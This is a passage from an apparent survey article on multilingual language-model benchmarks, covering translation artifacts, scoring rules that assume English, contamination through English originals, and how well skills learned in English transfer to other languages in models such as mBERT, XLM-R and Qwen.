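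Translation also preserves weaknesses of the English items. Conneau and colleagues found that in every XNLI language, a translation of "no", "not" or "never" is among the two strongest cues for contradiction, as negation is in MNLI.

*On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (2019) introduced XQuAD, a translated version of part of SQuAD. It contains 240 paragraphs and 1,190 questions from SQuAD 1.1's development set in English and ten other languages. The researchers marked the start and end of each answer with symbols, professional translators kept the symbols around the corresponding words, and a program checked that none were missing. The translators received each article's paragraphs and questions together to keep the wording consistent. Translating whole paragraphs is expensive, which may be why XQuAD has only about a ninth of the questions in SQuAD's development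 set. A score of 80 on XQuAD has a standard error of up to 1.2 points.

*The Belebele Benchmark* (2023) presents the same 900 multiple-choice reading questions, each with four options, in 122 languages and varieties. The questions cover 488 short passages from FLORES, a collection of professional translations made for testing translation programs. The paper claims that Belebele "poses an equivalent challenge in all languages", mainly because the questions are the same and fluent readers can answer them. Fluent readers' success shows that the questions are usable, but translation can make a question harder for a model even when people have no trouble with it.

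### How separate translation changes the items

Translators who work on two sentences separately may choose different words for the same thing. In the invented pair "The ferry left late because of the fog" and "The ferry left late", every word of the second sentence appears in the first. In Spanish, the first might become "El ferri salió tarde por la niebla" and the second "El transbordador zarpó con retraso." Both translations are correct and the label is still "entailment", but the sentences now share only the word "El". Models fine-tuned on MNLI tend to treat shared words as a sign of entailment, so they are more likely to get the Spanish pair wrong, even if they process Spanish well.

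In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) measured the effect of such accidental changes. They fine-tuned XLM-R, a version of RoBERTa pre-trained on 100 languages, on two versions of MNLI's training set: the original English, and an English paraphrase made by machine-translating each sentence into Finnish and back, which also reduces the overlap between sentences. If XNLI's lower scores outside English came only from the change of language, paraphrasing the English training data would not raise them.

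But the paraphrased training data did raise average accuracy in the 14 other languages on XNLI's development set, from 80.4 to 82.7. English accuracy fell slightly, from 90.4 to 89.5, so the gap between English and the other languages shrank from 10.0 points to 6.8. The model trained on the original English had chosen "entailment" for only 27.0% of the translated pairs, although a third of them have that label. The model trained on the paraphrased data chose it for 33.1%.

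Artetxe and colleagues then needed a test originally written in a language other than English. Native speakers wrote 2,490 Spanish pairs based on texts from five websites, including a newspaper and a celebrity magazine, and professionals translated the pairs into English. The table shows XLM-R's accuracy on this set and on XNLI.

| Test set | Trained on original English | Trained on paraphrased English |
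|---|---|---|
| XNLI, English original | 90.5 | 89.7 |
| XNLI, Spanish translation | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| New set, Spanish original | 81.0 | 80.8 |
| New set, English translation | 77.5 | 78.8 |

Paraphrased training data helped only on the translated sets. The model trained on original English scored 3.5 points higher in Spanish than in English on the new set, but 5.0 points lower in Spanish on XNLI. If translation lowers scores equally in both directions, and the switch to Spanish lowers them equally in both sets, these figures imply a loss of about 4.3 points from translation and only 0.8 from Spanish. This estimate is rough, and Spanish is close to English, so the loss from the language itself is probably larger in Swahili or Urdu.

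The paraphrased data improved the model only on some kinds of items. Its accuracy fell from 78.4 to 60.6 on a separate English test of opposites such as "hot" and "cold", but rose from 67.3 to 76.7 on items with misleading word overlap.

The real artifact may instead be the high overlap in the English items, which translation partly removes. Artetxe and colleagues accept that this view is reasonable. The English score would then be too high, rather than the other scores too low, but in both cases the gap between them does not measure cross-lingual transfer alone.

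This problem seems smaller in XQuAD. Paraphrasing the training data changed XLM-R's average score on it by at most half a point, probably because the translators worked on questions and paragraphs together. Artetxe and colleagues therefore recommend translating whole documents if a test has to start in English. They also suggest writing original items in every language, or writing them in a language other than English and translating them into English and the other languages. *Translation Deserves Better* (2024) reports translation artifacts in questions about images as well.

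### False gaps in a mathematics test

MGSM is a set of 250 English school mathematics problems professionally translated into ten languages. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found that GPT-5 solved 97.6% of them in English but only 80.0% in French. French has plenty of training text, and the other models they tested also did worse in French, so they examined the test itself.

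Some of the gap came from the scoring program, which read numbers in the English format. A French answer may use a dot to separate thousands and a comma for decimals. The program read "2.000" (two thousand) as 2 and "12,00" (twelve) as 1200. Changing how the program extracted the answer raised GPT-5's French score to 90.0.

Other errors were in the translations. In one problem, "every second glass" costs 60% of the full price of $5. The German version applies the discount to "each additional glass", which makes four glasses cost $14 instead of $16, so a model that understood the German correctly would be marked wrong. Another German question asks how many girls are in the Girl Scouts, while the English asks how many are not. Peter and colleagues also reworded 22 of the English problems, mostly because they were ambiguous. With both the scoring and the questions corrected, GPT-5 scored 99.6%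 in English and 98.4% in French, a difference of three problems.

The way the researchers corrected the questions probably makes the remaining gap look too small. They selected translated problems that most strong models got wrong and had Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate them. If models still failed, they repeated the retranslation or reworded the problem. This would fix mistranslations, but it could also replace a correct but difficult sentence with an easier one. It would also miss errors that models could work around by guessing, such as a "Tuesday" that had become "Thursday", which the researchers found only by hand.

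The correction for number formats does not have this weakness, and it accounts for more than half of the improvement in GPT-5's French score. Some gaps remained after all the corrections. GPT OSS 20B, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili. The study therefore shows that much of the original gap for strong models was false, but not that models do equally well in all languages.

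### Adapting the items

An adapted test keeps part of the English original and replaces the rest with local material. *MLQA* (Lewis, Oğuz and colleagues, 2019) adapts SQuAD's format this way in English and six other languages: Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi, Vietnamese and Chinese. It uses existing Wikipedia articles in each language and translates only the questions.

First, a program looked for sentences with the same meaning in articles on the same topic. It found 5.4 million matches between English and German, but only 1,340 sentences that appeared in all seven languages, many of them from the opening of an article. Lewis and colleagues therefore drew from the 385,396 sentences that appeared in English and three other languages.

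Online workers then wrote English questions with answers in those sentences. Professional translators translated each question and marked the answer in the other language's article, and language experts reviewed 2% of the translations. The researchers dropped an item for a language if that language's article did not contain the answer, which happened for 6.6% of the items in Vietnamese and 21.9% in German. MLQA has 12,738 questions in English and between 5,029 and 6,006 in each other language, several times as many as XQuAD.

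This method avoids paying for translated passages, but the passages now differ between languages, and one may be longer or clearer than another. They may also not be fully native, since Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers often translate Wikipedia articles from English. The questions still cover what English-speaking workers found worth asking.

Global MMLU extends MMLU, a widely used set of English multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, to 42 languages. A question about American law is still about American law when it is translated well into Swahili, so annotators labeled a sample of the questions for cultural content and found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture or region. Developers can report a separate score for these questions to show whether a model's weakness in Swahili is limited to Western topics, but the labeling doesn't add any questions about East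 Africa.

### Writing new items

Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) built *TyDi QA*, a native counterpart to SQuAD in 11 languages, including Finnish, Bengali, Swahili and Thai. They chose languages that differ widely in grammar and in how much text is available. English is one of the 11, but it is included only to help developers find faults in their systems.

Native speakers saw the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and wrote a question they wanted answered, without having seen the answer. The question could be about a different topic, so someone who saw "Apple is a fruit" might ask which disease Steve Jobs died of. A Google search then found the most relevant Wikipedia article in the same language. Annotators marked the paragraph with the answer and the shortest sufficient answer within it, or indicated that there was none.

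The questions in TyDi QA reflect what their writers were curious about. One writer asked in Bengali what sapodilla, a tropical fruit, tastes like, which someone writing in English would be unlikely to ask. The writers had not seen the answers, so they could not copy their wording. In Arabic, a TyDi QA question shares an average of 0.26 words with the text around its answer, compared with 0.61 in MLQA and 1.29 in XQuAD. TyDi QA would therefore be much harder for a system that only matches words.

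Annotators had to score at least 90% on a training task, which they repeated during the project. Linguists then checked 200 development items in Finnish and Russian. They judged 93% of the short answers correct, but only 85% of the decisions that an article contained no answer.

When a test uses natural questions, researchers can't use it to compare languages. In TyDi QA, Wikipedia articles contained a short answer to 69% of the Arabic questions but 22% of the Swahili ones. When Clark and colleagues scored one annotator's short answers against those of two others, the F1 was 93.3 in Telugu and 53.3 in Japanese. A system that scored 60 in both languages would score far below people in Telugu but above them in Japanese. Clark and colleagues tell readers not to compare TyDi QA scores across languages.

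The same limit applies to the national suites that followed GLUE. CLUE for Chinese and KLEJ for Polish each have nine tasks, as GLUE does, but the tasks are different. KLUE has eight Korean tasks built from scratch, including some that GLUE lacks, such as finding the grammatical structure of a sentence. Russian SuperGLUE follows the design of SuperGLUE, and IndicGLUE covers 11 Indian languages. Scores of 80 on KLUE and 80 on GLUE are not equivalent, but a Korean team can still use KLUE to test whether ALBERT's method beats BERT's in Korean, without any English score.

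Exams are a cheaper source of native questions, as they were for RACE. EXAMS contains more than 24,000 secondary-school questions in 16 languages, although many test knowledge of a school subject rather than understanding of a passage. INCLUDE gathers exam questions from local sources in 44 languages. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, object that INCLUDE's topics differ between languages. If the German questions cover driving rules and the French ones don't, a gap between the scores may come from the topic. The three researchers also found that more than 96% of one model's INCLUDE errors in Bengali and Chinese came from gaps in knowledge, and hardly any from misunderstanding the question. INCLUDE is therefore a useful test of local knowledge, but weak evidence of how well a model reads Bengali.

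A program can also make native test items. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) describes MultiBLiMP, a test in 101 languages. Linguists had already labelled the grammar of many sentences in these languages, and a program changed one word ending in each sentence to make it ungrammatical, as in "The dogs barks." A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. This method produced 121,305 sentence pairs without translators or question writers, including pairs in extinct languages such as Hittite. However, the test covers only agreement between the subject and the verb or participle, so it does not measure whether a model understands a paragraph.

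### Scoring rules that assume English

SQuAD's token F1 treats two forms of a word as different words, which matters little in English. If the accepted answer is "Helsinki" and a system returns "in Helsinki", precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. Finnish expresses "in" with an ending, so the same answer is the single word "Helsingissä", which does not match "Helsinki" and gets an F1 of 0. According to Clark and colleagues, a typical Finnish noun has about 140 forms, so a correct answer can lose credit in many ways.

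Counting shared characters instead of shared words would help. "Helsingissä" has 11 letters and "Helsinki" has 8, and 7 of them match, so the F1 would be 2 × 7 / (11 + 8) = 0.74. But this rule would also give 0.75 to an answer of 1612 when the right year is 1512, and the word-based rule gives that wrong answer 0.

Languages written without spaces cause a different problem. Suppose the accepted Chinese answer is "北京" (Beijing) and a system returns "北京市" (Beijing City). A program that splits text at spaces treats each answer as one word, finds no match and gives an F1 of 0. If the program splits Chinese text into characters instead, two of the three characters in the system's answer match, so precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8.

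Lewis and colleagues made a similar change for Chinese in MLQA. They also removed punctuation in all scripts and ignored articles in Spanish, German and Vietnamese as well as English. The Arabic article is a prefix, which this procedure leaves in place, so "the symphony" and "symphony" still count as different words.

TyDi QA scores an answer by comparing its position in the article with the positions of the marked answers, so the text doesn't have to be split into words. This works only for systems that select a span, because an answer that a model writes itself has no position. Clark and colleagues also made a simpler version that uses SQuAD's scoring. They left out Thai and Japanese because the lack of spaces broke some existing tools.

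The number of accepted answers also affects scores. SQuAD's development questions have several each, while MLQA's have one. The larger BERT scored 91.0 on SQuAD 1.1 and 80.2 on the English part of MLQA. When Lewis and colleagues rescored SQuAD with one accepted answer per question, BERT's score fell to 84.8, so more than half of the 10.8-point difference came from SQuAD's additional accepted answers.

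Digits can cause the largest scoring errors. In Bengali, models sometimes wrote their MGSM answers in Bengali numerals, which the original scoring program did not match with the official answers. After Peter and colleagues corrected the answer extraction, including its handling of these numerals, the score of Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 45.2% to 86.4% on the same questions.

Developers could instead have another language model judge whether an answer is right, which would allow for differences in word endings and spelling. But Uppadhyay and colleagues cite several studies in which the models' judgments often differed from people's, especially in languages with few resources.

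### Leakage through the English original

A model may have learned the answers to a Swahili test from the English version, even if it has never seen the Swahili one. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite experiments by Yao and colleagues (2024) in which models contaminated with an English test also scored higher on its translations.

Such leakage can make the model look more capable in Swahili than it is. If it raises the English score more than the Swahili one, it also makes the gap between the languages look larger than it is.

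Uppadhyay and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing seven models' performance on each test's original items with that on paraphrases. On MGSM, the model did significantly better on the original wording in 45.5% of model-language combinations. The figure was 1.7% for Global MMLU and 1.0% for INCLUDE, both below the roughly 5% expected by chance.

The low contamination figure for Global MMLU is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method detects whether a model has memorised a particular wording. A model that learned the answer from the English MMLU could do equally well on a Swahili question and its paraphrase, so the method would not detect the contamination. The researchers also warn that their tools may work less well in languages with few resources, where good paraphrases are harder to generate. Low rates in those languages could mean that the method missed contamination.

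Tests written natively in another language have no English original through which their questions could leak. The questions can still leak directly if they come from exams already online.

### Choosing a test for a given claim

The table lists the main benchmarks by the source of their items. The language counts include English where a benchmark covers it.

| Benchmark | English counterpart | Languages | Source of the items |
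|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | MNLI, in GLUE | 15 | Sentences translated separately |
| CLUE, KLEJ, KLUE | GLUE | 1 each | Mostly native text |
| XQuAD | SQuAD 1.1 | 11 | Paragraphs and questions translated together |
| MLQA | SQuAD 1.1 | 7 | Local articles, translated questions |
| TyDi QA | SQuAD | 11 | Native questions and articles |
| Belebele | RACE | 122 | Translated passages and questions |
| EXAMS | RACE | 16 | School exams |
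| Global MMLU | MMLU | 42 | Translated, with cultural labels |
| INCLUDE | MMLU | 44 | Local exams |

The right choice depends on the claim:

- **"This training method also works in Korean."** Use a native Korean test and compare models trained with and without the method.
- **"The model can do in Hindi what it learned in English."** Use a test with the same questions in both languages, preferably one whose translators saw the whole text. If possible, add a set that started in a language other than English.
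- **"Models that are better in English are also better in Hindi."** Use tests of the same skill, and check that the scoring rules suit both languages.
- **"The model is useful to Bengali speakers."** Use questions that Bengali speakers wrote because they wanted the answers.
- **"The model is worse in French than in English."** Before believing the gap, read some of the items it got right only in English, and check both the translation and the scoring.
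- **Any claim based on a translated test.** Find out whether the English original was public before the model's training data was collected.

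## Training on English examples and testing in another language

XNLI has Swahili test items, but its training examples were originally in English. Researchers can therefore use it to measure cross-lingual transfer, usually in four steps:

1. Pre-train one model on unlabelled text in many languages, including English and Swahili.
2. Fine-tune it on English examples, such as MNLI's training set.
3. Choose the settings by the model's score on English development data.
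4. Test the model on the Swahili items.

Researchers call this "zero-shot" transfer because the model has had no labelled Swahili examples. They usually compare it with two methods that need a translation program. In translate-test, the program translates the Swahili test items into English, and a model trained on English examples labels them. In translate-train, the program translates the English training examples into Swahili, and researchers fine-tune a multilingual model on the translations. After training, only translate-test still needs the program, which it runs on every new item.

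### Results from 2019 and 2020

Google's multilingual BERT, or mBERT, has the same design as the smaller English BERT but was pre-trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. The training text included no matched translations and no language labels. Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, tested mBERT on five tasks in a total of 39 languages and found it competitive with the best published transfer methods on each task.

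*Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) then introduced XLM-R, a model pre-trained on more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages. The table gives the paper's comparison of accuracy on XNLI.

| Method | English | Spanish | Swahili | Average of 15 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, English examples | 82.1 | 74.3 | 50.4 | 66.3 |
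| XLM-R, English examples | 89.1 | 85.1 | 73.9 | 80.9 |
| RoBERTa, translate-test | 91.3 | 84.3 | 66.7 | 77.8 |
| XLM-R, translate-train in all languages | 89.1 | 86.6 | 78.0 | 83.6 |

After training on English examples, mBERT scored 7.8 points lower in Spanish than in English and 31.7 points lower in Swahili. XLM-R reduced these gaps to 4.0 and 15.2 points. Guessing would score 33.3, so mBERT's margin over guessing in Swahili was only 35% of its margin in English, compared with 73% for XLM-R.

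The gap between XLM-R's English and Spanish scores may come mostly from translating the test items. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre's test with Spanish originals implied that translation lowers XLM-R's score by about four points, which is the whole gap. The Swahili gap is too large to explain this way, unless the Swahili translations are much worse than the Spanish ones.

XLM-R's figures are also slightly inflated, because Conneau and colleagues used development items in all 15 languages to choose among versions of the model. They acknowledge that this is not fully zero-shot. When another team used only English development data, XLM-R averaged 79.2 and scored 17.5 points lower in Swahili than in English.

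XLM-R did better than translate-test in both Spanish and Swahili, although RoBERTa was stronger in English. XLM-R did best when fine-tuned on the training data translated into all the languages, which raised its average outside English by 2.9 points. Some of that gain probably comes from a better fit to the test rather than a better grasp of the languages, since Artetxe and colleagues had gained 2.3 points just by paraphrasing the English examples.

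### XTREME and question answering

Hu, Ruder and colleagues (2020) used only English development data in *XTREME*, a suite of nine tasks covering 40 languages. Before *XTREME*, researchers had evaluated transfer on a wide range of unconnected tasks, according to *XTREME-R* (2021), a harder successor.

For XQuAD, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on English SQuAD. mBERT's exact-match score was 56.9 in Spanish and 40.1 in Turkish, about 15 and 32 points below the score of roughly 72 that their results imply for English. Some of the Turkish gap may come from exact-match scoring, because Turkish, like Finnish, adds many endings to its words. The average gap across the ten non-English languages was 25.0 points for mBERT and 16.3 for XLM-R.

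XLM-R helped much less with grammar. When the task was to label each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech, the gap between English and the other languages was 25.5 points for mBERT and 24.3 for XLM-R. Training on 1,000 labelled sentences in each target language helped far more, raising mBERT's average score on this task from 71.5 to 87.6.

For question answering, training on 1,000 examples in the target language did not improve on training with a larger English set. On a simplified version of TyDi QA, mBERT had an F1 of 59.7 after training on 3,696 English questions, 58.7 after training on 1,000 questions in the target language, and 74.5 after training on the full set in each language. A team with a small labelling budget would therefore gain more by labelling data for grammatical analysis than for question answering.

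Translate-test also did well in question answering. With Google's own translation program, an English BERT model scored 72.1 on TyDi QA, compared with 65.1 for XLM-R. The comparison is slightly uneven because Hu and colleagues dropped a few questions whose answers they could not find after translation.

A machine-translated test can make a translate-train model look much better than it is. On the Thai version of XQuAD, mBERT fine-tuned on machine-translated examples had an F1 of 79.5 on a machine-translated test, but only 36.9 on a professionally translated one. mBERT fine-tuned on the English examples scored about 42 on both. Hu and colleagues concluded that models trained on translations learn to exploit peculiarities of translated text.

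### How a skill can transfer between languages

Researchers did not train mBERT to match words across languages, so its success at cross-lingual transfer needed explaining. *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) describes the mechanism as still not fully understood. Much of the early evidence concerns the model's vocabulary, its shared parameters and the similarity between languages.

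mBERT splits text into words and word fragments from a single vocabulary for all 104 languages. Some pieces, such as "DNA", appear in both English and Chinese text. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) suggested that pieces common to all languages, such as numbers and web addresses, make the model's representations of those languages more similar. The model has to represent "2019" the same way in every language, which may lead it to represent the surrounding words similarly too.

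If transfer depended mainly on recognising pieces from the training examples, it should fail when two languages share few of them. Pires and colleagues tested this by training models to find names of people, places and organisations in one language and testing them in another, for every pair among 16 languages. They measured the overlap between the pieces in the training names (*E*_train) and those in the test names (*E*_eval):

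Overlap = number of pieces in both sets / number of pieces in either set

The English-only BERT did worse as the overlap shrank, and its F1 was near zero for languages in different scripts. mBERT's F1 hardly depended on overlap, and stayed between 40 and 70 even for language pairs with almost none. After training on Urdu, which uses Arabic script, mBERT labelled parts of speech in Hindi with 91.1% accuracy, compared with 97.1% after training on Hindi. Urdu and Hindi are very similar apart from their scripts, so this is an unusually easy case. After training on English, its accuracy in Japanese was only 49.4%.

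These results show that the names need not overlap, but mBERT still learned all its languages with one vocabulary. *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, which introduced XQuAD, removed this shared vocabulary. The researchers pre-trained a model on one language, froze its inner layers, and trained only a new set of word vectors on text in another language. The resulting model was competitive with mBERT, so transfer can't require a shared vocabulary.

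**Shared parameters.** mBERT processes every language with the same layers, which could encourage it to represent similar meanings in similar ways. Pires and colleagues looked for this in mBERT before any fine-tuning. They took 5,000 English sentences with their German translations, turned each sentence into a vector *v*, and calculated the average difference between the languages:

Average shift = (1/*M*) × Σ (*v*_German − *v*_English)

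Here *M* is the number of pairs. They added this one shift to each English vector and looked for the nearest German vector. In all but the lowest layers, the nearest vector belonged to the correct translation more than half the time. Much of the difference between the vectors for an English sentence and its German translation is therefore the same for every sentence. A classifier trained on English vectors could also work on German ones.

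Joint training may not be essential for this either. Conneau and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found that BERT models trained separately on different languages develop similar representations.

Wu and Dredze found that mBERT, when trained on English, did better in a language with similar structure. They trained it to identify which word each word in a sentence depends on. It was right for 80.6% of words in Norwegian, whose word order is close to that of English, but only 36.6% in Japanese. When trained on Japanese, it was right for 94.2%, so Japanese sentences were not unusually hard.

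Pires and colleagues also grouped languages by word order. English puts the verb between the subject and the object, while Japanese and Hindi put it at the end. The table gives the average accuracy in tagging parts of speech for models trained in one language and tested in another.

| | Tested on verb-middle languages | Tested on verb-final languages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a verb-middle language | 81.6 | 66.5 |
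| Trained on a verb-final language | 64.0 | 64.2 |

They concluded that transfer works best between languages with the same word order. The top row supports this, but the right-hand column does not, because training on a verb-final language was no better for other verb-final languages than training on a verb-middle one. Most of the verb-middle languages are also related European languages, so their high score may come as much from shared words and grammar as from the position of the verb.

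### What limits transfer

As researchers add languages to a model of fixed size, it has fewer parameters for each one. Conneau and colleagues measured the effect by pre-training models of the same size on different numbers of languages. Going from 7 to 15 languages helped, especially for languages with little text, but adding more lowered accuracy, which they called "the curse of multilinguality." Average XNLI accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

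Larger models reduce the problem. When Conneau and colleagues widened the layers, a model trained on 30 languages matched the one trained on 7. XLM-R, which has 550 million parameters and covers 100 languages, averaged 91.8 on six GLUE development sets, one point below the English-only RoBERTa.

The vocabulary is also limited in size, and a smaller one splits words into more fragments, particularly in languages that supply little of the pre-training text. A fragment usually conveys less than a whole word. When Conneau and colleagues enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 pieces, XNLI accuracy rose by 2.8 points. They narrowed the model's layers to keep the total number of parameters constant, so the gain did not come from a larger model.

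Lack of text is a separate problem. Conneau and colleagues pre-trained BERT models on Swahili alone. These scored 60.1 on XNLI with text from Wikipedia and 70.8 with the much larger collection from the web. More text also helped multilingual models. The smaller version of XLM-R has the same number and width of layers as mBERT, but it scored 66.5 in Swahili, compared with mBERT's 50.4. In English, its lead was only 3.7 points. XLM-R also had a larger vocabulary, so web text may not explain the whole difference.

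The amount of text in a language still matters for recent models. Chen and Jumelet averaged the results of the largest model from each of six families, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, on MultiBLiMP, the test of grammatical agreement in 101 languages. Before post-training, the models chose the grammatical sentence 97.9% of the time in the seven languages with the most web text and 65.3% in the 36 with the least, compared with 50% for guessing.

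Post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, mostly uses languages with plenty of data. It lowered accuracy to 94.5% in the seven best-resourced languages and 62.5% in the 36 with the least text. Chen and Jumelet conclude that it does the most harm in languages with little text. The losses are similar in percentage points, but the models lost 18% of their above-chance performance in the languages with little text and 7% in those with the most. The effect of the training may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the researchers presented the sentences to the post-trained models in a chat format and to the other models as plain text.

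### Whether English is the best training language

Researchers usually train on English because most labelled examples are in English. Hu and colleagues accepted that English is not the best training language for every target language, but wrote that it was the most useful in practice. With one training language, a team also has to fine-tune each model only once per task.

The best training language depends on the task as well as the target language. In Pires and colleagues' experiments with part-of-speech tagging, mBERT scored 91.3% on Spanish after training on Italian and 85.9% after training on English. On Italian, it scored 93.7% after training on Spanish and 91.6% after training on English. For German, training on English worked slightly better than training on Spanish or Italian. When the task was to find names, English was the best of the three foreign languages available for each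 of German, Dutch and Spanish. The training sets came from different sources, so some of these differences may be due to the examples rather than the language.

A team with labelled data in a close relative of its target language should therefore try training on that data before using English. If the only alternative to English is a small or poorly labelled dataset, training on English may still give better results.

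### Mathematical reasoning in newer models

Developers now seldom fine-tune models on English sentence pairs, but they do train them to reason, and much of that training is in English. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this training helps in other languages.

The experiment started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 1,000 English mathematics problems. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a program gave each solution a reward. The right answer counted for 80% of the reward, the format for 10% and using the requested language for 10%. The training then made solutions with above-average rewards more likely.

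GPT-4o translated the 500 problems in the test, MATH500, into ten languages. Yang and colleagues told the model to answer in the language of the question. They then repeated the training with the same 1,000 problems in additional languages. None of the training sets included Swahili.

| Training | English | Swahili | Average of the ten other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 18.0 | 48.5 |
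| English | 79.2 | 19.4 | 51.7 |
| English and Russian | 78.4 | 26.2 | 55.8 |
| English and seven other languages | 76.6 | 33.8 | 57.8 |

Training on English raised the English score by 4.4 points and the scores in other languages by an average of 3.2, so much of the gain transferred, but Swahili gained only 1.4 points. Adding Russian to the training data raised the Swahili score by another 6.8 points, although the model had not been trained on any Swahili problems. Yang and colleagues found that German, Bengali and Chinese worked about as well as Russian, and that the first added language brought the largest improvement. Each later language raised the average by half a point or less, which is too little to distinguish from chance on 500 problems.

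Adding Russian also doubled the number of training examples. To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues trained another model on 2,000 different English problems. Its average over all eleven languages was 55.8, compared with 54.2 for 1,000 English problems and 57.9 for English and Russian. More English data could therefore have produced a little under half of the gain from adding Russian.

English does not seem to have a special role either. Training only on Chinese gave an average of 55.0, slightly above the English figure, and adding Russian raised it to 58.1. Whether training started with English or Chinese, the improvement came from adding another language.

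The training method also affects scores in other languages. When Yang and colleagues trained the same model to imitate written solutions to the English problems, its English score rose by 2 points, but its average in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu fell from 27.4 to 22.1. Reward-based training raised that average to 29.5. The comparison used one model and one small training set, so the result may not hold for every model.

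They also report a transferability index, which is easy to misread. It starts from the relative gain in each language:

Relative gain = (score after training − score before) / score before

The index divides the average relative gain in the untrained languages by that in the training languages. For English-only training it is 1.16. The other languages gained fewer points than English, 3.2 against 4.4, but their relative gain was larger because they started from much lower scores. Relative gains can be very large when a model starts near zero. In Tibetan, a Llama model went from 0.8% to 15.0%, a relative gain of 1,775%, but still got 85% of the problems wrong. Yang and colleagues advise reading the index together with the accuracies.

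Newer models have much smaller gaps. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including some from 2026, and concluded that transfer was nearly solved on the corrected version of MGSM, the school mathematics test.

### The language in which models reason

Yang and colleagues also ran their test without telling the models which language to use. The model trained only on English answered in the wrong language 76% of the time, presumably in English. Its average accuracy was 57.8%, up from 54.2% when it had to use the language of the question. The model trained on English and Russian answered in the right language almost every time and scored 58.4%.

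The bilingual model led by 3.7 points when both models had to use the question's language, but by only 0.6 when they could choose the language. Training in Russian seems to have taught the model little new mathematics. It mainly let the model write solutions in the user's language without losing accuracy.

Large reasoning models usually avoid this difficulty by working in English and translating only the final answer. Skorobogat and colleagues examined the reasoning that several models wrote on translated competition mathematics and on INCLUDE, the collection of local exam questions. It was almost always in English, even when the question and answer were in another language. They also classified one large Qwen model's mistakes on the mathematics problems. In French, Russian and Thai, every mistake came from faulty reasoning rather than from misunderstanding the question.

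If a model works in English whatever the language of the question, a mathematics test in Thai mostly measures whether it can read the problem and then solve it in English. This resembles translate-test, except that one model both translates and solves the problem. A model that scores well is useful to a Thai speaker who needs only the answer, but the score is weak evidence that the model can explain the solution in Thai.

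Written reasoning does not reveal everything a model computes. A model could write in Thai while relying internally on representations closer to English, or write in English while using representations common to many languages. Bajpai and colleagues cite studies that found evidence inside models of shared multilingual computation and, in some cases, of processing that passes through English. Pires and colleagues' results for mBERT fit the idea of shared computation. Their method for matching translations became less accurate in the last few layers, possibly because choosing a word requires language-specific information.

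## Whether better English scores come with better scores elsewhere

A Chinese team deciding whether to replace BERT's training method with ALBERT's needs evidence of method transfer. A Thai company deciding whether to choose the model that scores best in English needs evidence that scores in English and Thai rise together. Success at cross-lingual transfer does not establish either one.

### BERT's successors in Chinese

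Soon after BERT appeared, teams began applying its method to text in their own languages. CamemBERT and FlauBERT, for example, are French models. Their developers compared them with multilingual models such as mBERT. These comparisons show whether pre-training on French alone is worthwhile, but not whether RoBERTa's method beats BERT's in French.

*AMBERT* (Zhang, Li and Li, 2020) allows a rough comparison, since it lists scores for English and Chinese versions of four models. The Chinese average covers the nine tasks of CLUE, the Chinese counterpart to GLUE. The English average covers GLUE without WNLI, plus SQuAD and RACE.

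| Model | Chinese average | English average |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72.59 | 78.7 |
| XLNet | 73.00 | 78.6 |
| ALBERT | 73.05 | 80.1 |
| RoBERTa | 74.38 | 82.7 |

The models rank in almost the same order in both languages, but the gains over BERT are mostly smaller in Chinese. RoBERTa leads BERT by 4.0 points in English and 1.8 in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues warn that the Chinese models had different training text and procedures, so their scores are only a reference. The Chinese ALBERT also has five times as many parameters as the English one in the table.

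ALBERT's Chinese results resemble its English results more closely on individual tasks than on average. In Chinese, it beat BERT by 5.8 points on C3, a multiple-choice reading test, and by 4.7 on CMRC 2018, where the answer is a span of the text, as in SQuAD. It scored lower than BERT on five of the other seven tasks. In English, too, ALBERT's advantage was much larger on RACE than on MNLI.

### One idea tested in Chinese and English

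Zhang and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on their own idea about the units a model splits text into. English BERT uses words and word fragments, and Chinese BERT uses single characters. Both languages also have larger units, such as the phrase "ice cream" in English and words of several characters in Chinese. Their model, AMBERT, processes each text twice, once in small units and once in large ones, with the same parameters both times except for the vectors that represent the units.

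For each language, the researchers pre-trained three models with the same text and settings: a BERT using small units, a BERT using large units and an AMBERT. The reading columns average several measures on development and test items, so their absolute scores are not comparable between languages.

| Model | Chinese classification | Chinese reading | GLUE without WNLI | English reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
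| BERT, small units | 71.9 | 74.5 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
| BERT, large units | 73.7 | 65.8 | 80.7 | – |
| AMBERT | 74.7 | 77.5 | 82.7 | 78.6 |

AMBERT came first in every column, so the method transferred. Simply switching BERT to larger units raised the average on Chinese classification by 1.8 points but lowered the GLUE average by 0.9. Testing larger units only on GLUE would therefore have missed their benefit for Chinese classification.

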